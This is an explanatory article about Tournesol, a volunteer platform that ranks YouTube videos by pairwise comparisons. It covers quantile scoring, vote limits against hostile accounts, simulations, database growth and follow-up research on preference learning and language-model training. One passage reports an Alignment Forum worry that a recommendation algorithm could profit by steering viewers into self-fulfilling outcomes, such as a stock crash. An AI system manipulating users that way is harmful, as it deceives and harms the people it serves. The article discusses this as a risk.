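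Suppose 60 percent of a large group give a video a score of 3 and the other 40 percent give it −3. Its median is 3 and its 20 percent quantile is −3. If everyone gives another video a 1, its median and 20 percent quantile are both 1. Ranking by the median puts the divisive video first, while ranking by the 20 percent quantile puts the broadly approved one first. Hoang and colleagues compare the aim of using the quantile to that of Community Notes, Twitter's system for adding context to posts.

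They also tried quantiles from 10 to 80 percent on 484 Tournesol videos, each with at least 100 comparisons from at least ten people. The videos that dropped the most places in the ranking were political or dealt with divisive subjects such as eating meat. The method is meant to do this, but it can also lower the rank of an accurate and important video that angers a fifth of its raters.

One full vote can move a global score by at most 0.1. For display, the software converts a score *x* to 100*x*/√(1 + *x*²), on a scale from −100 to 100, so a full vote can move a displayed score near zero by about 10 points. Tournesol does not recommend videos with a displayed score below 20. Two full votes can raise a video only to 19.6, so Hoang and colleagues conclude that a video needs at least three contributors to be recommended.

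This calculation counts supporters at full force. But for the result to settle at the 20 percent quantile, people who score a video below its global score must pull it down four times as hard as those who score it above pull it up. A supporter with a full vote can then raise the score by only 0.025, and a video needs at least nine such supporters to reach 20.

The quantile makes it harder to promote a bad video but easier to suppress a good one. Suppose ten fully trusted contributors publicly give a video high scores. They can raise its displayed score to about 24. The rules on voting rights allow untrusted accounts a combined total of up to three votes on this video, and if hostile accounts use all three against it, the score falls to about −5. A median would give votes for and against the video equal weight, so the ten supporters would easily outweigh the three hostile votes.

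### Tests on simulated contributors

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on artificial communities of 30 people and 50 items, with 100 random seeds. Trustworthy people had similar but not identical preferences, and untrustworthy people had the opposite of the shared preference. The researchers varied the share of trustworthy people from 1 to 100 percent and the limit on a full vote from 0.1 to 3. They then measured how closely the global scores correlated with the true ones.

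The correlation rose with the share of trustworthy people. When most people were trustworthy, looser limits gave more accurate scores, because a strict limit also restricts honest contributors. Tournesol's limit of 0.1 was the strictest tested, so the site trades some accuracy for resilience.

A second test, with 100 items, varied how strongly people preferred to rate videos they liked. This bias made the global scores less accurate, especially when a strict limit in Mehestan left the software almost unable to rescale anyone's scores. Limiting each person's effect on the common scale thus reduces accuracy, as limiting their vote does.

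The simulations were easier for Solidago to withstand than a real attack would be. The artificial contributors answered according to the same kind of model that the software uses to interpret answers, and the untrustworthy ones did not concentrate on videos with few raters. According to the published settings, the simulations combined scores with a regularised median instead of the 20 percent quantile, so they did not measure how well the quantile resists attempts to suppress a video. Hoang and colleagues proved limits for several individual steps but have no security guarantee for the whole system.

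## Reception, growth of the database and later research

Public discussion of Tournesol began before the 2021 paper. Early that year, a member of the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want, published a post called *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*. After reading an earlier white paper on the project and talking with Hoang, he asked whether Tournesol mattered for the safety of advanced AI as well as for social media.

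### The Alignment Forum

Hoang thought YouTube's recommendation algorithm had a high chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do any intellectual work a person can, within about ten years. The forum writer gave this a lower probability but no longer dismissed it. YouTube earns more when its recommendations improve, so it has a reason to keep enlarging the model behind them. The model could learn from everything on the site, where people were uploading 500 hours of video a minute. Google, which owns YouTube, could afford to train very large models.

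He worried most about self-fulfilling predictions. An algorithm that gains from predicting people correctly may also gain from making them more predictable. For example, it could recommend a video saying that a stock will crash, and viewers would then cause the crash by selling. A single recommendation has little influence on one person, but YouTube had about two billion users.

One commenter objected that a powerful enough algorithm would cost too much to run. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, cost about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), while YouTube's creators earned perhaps 1 to 3 cents per advertisement viewed. The commenter estimated that a model a hundred times larger would have to bring in about thirty times as much revenue. But the commenter had no figures for the algorithm's cost or revenue, and became less sure after recalling how much better GPT-3 was than a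 predecessor one-hundredth its size.

The same commenter pointed out that YouTube was not trying to build a general intelligence, so a company that was trying would probably build one first. This objection has held up better. The companies that now lead in general-purpose AI, including Google, set out to build it and did not develop it by enlarging a recommendation algorithm.

Another commenter questioned the worry about self-fulfilling predictions, because developers often choose a model by how well it predicts past data. The model cannot influence that data, so changing people's behaviour would not improve its score. The writer agreed that the problem applies more to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. He pointed to a paper that had tested such a method on YouTube.

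The writer also supported Tournesol for a reason that did not depend on any forecast. He expected it to produce a dataset for learning human values on an unheard-of scale, which researchers could use to compare learning methods. Because the data would include honest mistakes and real attacks, researchers could also use it to test which assumptions about data are realistic. He called the contributors experts, but the email check could not establish their expertise. A university address shows where someone works or studies, and a physics student with one could judge videos about vaccines.

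### Herd voting and self-selected voters

In 2022 the technology news site VentureBeat raised doubts about crowdsourced recommendations in general. Researchers had found that a single extra upvote on a Reddit comment could lead more people to upvote it. Sean Taylor, a co-author of a study on this effect, suggested that people rely on other votes when they are unsure, or that highly rated posts attract more attention and therefore more votes.

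Tournesol guards against the first of these by hiding other people's votes while a contributor compares two videos. The protection is incomplete because the contributor may have already seen a video's global score on its YouTube page, where the browser extension that Hoang and colleagues described in 2021 displays it. Attention can also build on itself. Tournesol recommends videos that already have high scores, so more people watch and compare them, and a video with more supporters can overcome more of the pull towards zero.

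VentureBeat also warned that people with a cause would be more eager to sign up, while others would never hear of the site or would lack the means to take part. In a public dataset of film ratings, men had supplied more ratings than women, and an algorithm trained on it gave women less relevant suggestions. Limits on each person's vote do not solve this problem, because a one-sided group can dominate the scores even if every member has one account and answers honestly.

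Hoang accepted these concerns but considered crowdsourcing a sensible replacement for a system that YouTube runs for profit. He told VentureBeat that the main limitation, "by far, is the lack of data". More contributors would make the scores more robust and cover more videos, but would reduce the bias only if they differed from existing contributors.

### How the database grew

In the first data, from spring 2021, a few contributors supplied most of the ratings and the majority supplied very few. Hoang and colleagues drew a graph in which each video was a point and a line joined any two videos that somebody had compared. The graph had a dense centre, but many videos were only weakly linked to the rest.

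Scores are harder to compare when few comparisons link one group of videos to another. Suppose a contributor compares two excellent videos with each other and two poor ones with each other, but never an excellent one with a poor one. The later software, which first scores each contributor's comparisons separately, would centre both pairs on zero. The better poor video would then have a higher individual score than the worse excellent one. One comparison between the pairs would begin to correct this.

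Hoang and colleagues published new totals in August 2023 and updated them in September 2024. The averages in the last two rows of the table are calculated from those totals.

| | August 2023 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Over 137,000 | Over 190,000 |
| Contributors | Over 7,000 | Over 10,000 |
| Videos | Over 27,000 | Over 35,000 |
| Comparisons per contributor | About 20 | About 19 |
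| Comparisons involving each video | About 10 | About 11 |

The database grew mainly by adding people and videos, and the average video had hardly more comparisons than a year earlier. Growth may also have slowed. The team reported over 2,000 new comparisons a week in August 2023, but the difference between the two totals averages roughly 1,000 a week.

Contributors also spread their comparisons unevenly across videos, which the averages don't show. The quantile test used 484 videos with at least 100 public comparisons from at least ten people, about 1.4 percent of the 35,000. The database therefore gives a well-supported collective judgment on a few hundred videos and much less evidence on the rest.

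### Use of the scores and their effect on viewers

Most people who see Tournesol's scores outside its website see them through the browser extension, which adds recommendations to YouTube's home page. A third-party tracker listed 2,647 users of the Firefox extension when its latest version was from September 2023. Mozilla's page has shown lower counts of 1,916 and 1,968 at different times. Another tracker listed more than 4,000 Chrome users in 2026. Together, the two browsers account for about 6,000 users, a tiny number compared with YouTube's audience.

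The project remained active in 2026. Tournesol updated its Firefox extension on 7 May and was still appealing on the extension's page for "a very large panel of citizens" to take part.

In 2024, Hoang and his colleagues reported only one deployment of the scoring software, on Tournesol itself. The 2021 paper's aim of making the large platforms' algorithms safe requires much wider use. Hoang told VentureBeat in 2022 that persuading big companies to use the scores would be a huge challenge, to be taken on after Tournesol had shown that it could reliably identify the best videos.

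They also listed measuring Tournesol's effect on what people watch as future work. They had not systematically collected user feedback, although several active contributors told them that the new software interpreted their comparisons much better. These comments provide little evidence about whether viewers choose different videos or learn more from them. Comparing people with and without the extension would not be enough either, because those who install it probably already care about what they watch, so a convincing study would have to assign the recommendations at random.

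### Scores for videos nobody has compared

The 2021 paper listed fourteen research problems, and the team made the clearest progress on those that mathematics could address. LipschiTrust let the team verify more contributors, and an adaptation of Mehestan reduced differences in rating style. Three later papers studied other problems on the list or closely related ones.

The 2021 authors hoped to predict a contributor's scores for unseen videos from information such as the channel or the captions. With only about ten comparisons per video, this could make the data much more useful. But prediction can break monotonicity, meaning that a judgment in a video's favour can lower its score. In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025), Fageot and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could predict scores while preserving monotonicity.

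In a simplified version of their example, a model scores videos by how much of some feature they contain. Video A has one unit of it and video B has two. When a contributor says that A is better, the model lowers the value of the feature, so A's score falls as well as B's. A third video without the feature keeps its score and may now rank above A, although the contributor never mentioned it.

Fageot and colleagues proved that the problem does not occur in a class of models that includes a simple treatment of YouTube channels. In that treatment, each video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and a score of its own. If a contributor prefers a video from one channel to a video from another, the first channel's score tends to rise, and so do the predicted scores of its other videos. The researchers compare this to a heat pump that moves heat from the losing video to the winning one.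 Some of the heat spreads to similar videos, but the winner never gets colder.

The tests of the method used synthetic data, with no Tournesol judgments. In one simulation of 20 items, repeated 1,000 times, a model given each item's category needed far fewer comparisons to reach a given accuracy than a model that treated every item separately. The simulated items resembled others in their category, so the gain on YouTube would depend on how much videos from the same channel resemble each other.

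Prediction would also create a security problem. In 2024 contributors could influence the global scores of only the videos they had compared, a restriction that Hoang and colleagues kept for security. If the software counted predicted opinions, a few hostile comparisons could affect every video on a channel. A channel owner could also earn a good score with careful videos and then publish a misleading one. The monotonicity theorem does not cover either kind of abuse.

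### Language models

The most ambitious hope in the 2021 paper was to use the database to train language models. The closest follow-up, *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025), studies the training methods themselves. It examines what happens to a model's answers when the model is trained on a person's preference for one answer over another.

Researchers experimented with six of Meta's Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained the models with Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. A training step sometimes lowered the preferred answer's score or raised the rejected answer's score. Other researchers had already seen preferred answers become less likely.

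Bareilles and colleagues then proved that a weaker guarantee holds for a wide range of methods, including this one. If a model is at a stable optimum and somebody adds a comparison with a very small weight, the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one does not shrink. Both scores can still fall. For example, the preferred answer might drop from 5 to 4 and the rejected one from 3 to 1, which widens the gap from 2 to 3. A third answer, which nobody judged, may become more likely.

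A guarantee for each answer's own score requires a condition that covers every possible response to a prompt, which the researchers consider very unlikely to hold for a language model. In contrast, Tournesol gives each video a separate score, so when a contributor strengthens a preference for one video over another, the preferred video's individual score rises or stays the same relative to every other video's.

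If a truthful answer can harm the option a person favours, that person has a reason to answer tactically or withdraw their data, so the problem affects honesty as well as accuracy. The result suggests that a trustworthy database would not be enough to make a language model trustworthy, because the training method can mishandle honest judgments.

The experiments used UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-generated feedback on model answers, rather than Tournesol's data. Tournesol's contributors compare videos, and the researchers needed judgments of text. The choice also shows how far the database was from the use intended in 2021. In 2024 Hoang and colleagues still listed training language models on Tournesol's judgments as future work.

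Both 2025 papers warn against training on judgments from people working in inhumane conditions, and they say companies collect most such data this way. A database built by volunteers avoids that objection but is much harder to enlarge.

### Comparisons and ratings together

*The Benefits of Diversity*, from February 2026, re-examines Tournesol's original decision to collect comparisons rather than ratings. Fageot, Hoang and three colleagues asked whether collecting both would work better. Ratings are quick to give, but they give little information about the order of the best items because many of these receive the maximum score. A viewer can easily tell a climate scientist's talk from a video denying climate change, but needs more thought to choose between two good explanations of the climate.

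Their model, SCoRa, treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. The software estimates this item's score from the data, and a favourable rating suggests that the real item belongs above it. Ratings and comparisons then contribute to the same scores. The researchers proved that raising a rating never lowers an item's score relative to the imaginary one. A new comparison widens the gap between two items only if the answer is stronger than the model predicted, so a mild preference for an item that was already far ahead reduces its lead.

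They tested the model's accuracy on synthetic data with known true scores. With a fixed budget for collecting judgments, a mixture of the two kinds could be more accurate than either alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the software directed comparisons towards those items. Tournesol meets the first condition because it recommends only videos with high scores. It did not meet the second in 2024, when contributors still mostly chose which videos to compare.

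Hoang and Fageot co-wrote all three follow-up papers, with some colleagues from universities in Prague and Grenoble. The work has come largely from people close to Tournesol and has mainly produced general methods. The forum writer had instead hoped for a dataset that other researchers would use as a benchmark.

### Questions about the contributors

Research moved more slowly on problems that require more knowledge of the contributors, such as how to recognise volitions. Hoang and colleagues credit *Volition Learning* (2023), by Mohamed Lechiakh and Tournesol co-author Alexandre Maurer, with starting work on algorithms that separate considered judgments from instinctive ones. Tournesol's own data might help, because some contributors answer only the main question while others also judge the optional criteria. Hoang and colleagues expect the second group's answers to be more thoughtful, but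 had not tested this by September 2024. People who judge every criterion may also hold different opinions from the rest, so a difference in answers would not by itself show the effect of reflection.

Expert weighting was an open problem in 2021. The team was exploring it when VentureBeat wrote about it in 2022, and it was again described as future work in 2024. Vouch records have a field for the type of vouch, which would allow one person to confirm another's degree or expertise, but in August 2023 proof of personhood was the only type in use. Hoang and colleagues also suggested asking organisations such as Amnesty or the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, which videos their members recommend most. This would avoid checking each expert separately, but somebody would still have to choose the organisations.

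The team also continued to suspect that some groups were heavily overrepresented among contributors. In 2024 it proposed predicting how people who do not use Tournesol would have voted, based on contributors who resemble them. If four-fifths of contributors were men, each woman's vote would need four times the weight of a man's to give both groups equal influence. A man could then quadruple his influence by claiming to be a woman, so the correction would need a way to verify personal details that many contributors prefer to keep private. Another proposal, liquid democracy, would let inactive people delegate their votes to someone they trust. This could include the views of more people without asking them to compare videos, but it would concentrate influence in the most popular delegates.

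Decentralisation had not progressed much either. The 2021 authors wanted to copy the data onto many contributors' devices and run the calculations there. In 2024 a central server still ran them, and each update took 40 minutes, so contributors could not immediately see what their comparisons had changed. Distributing the calculations would let contributors check the results without trusting Tournesol's server, but the team had not yet worked out how to do this.
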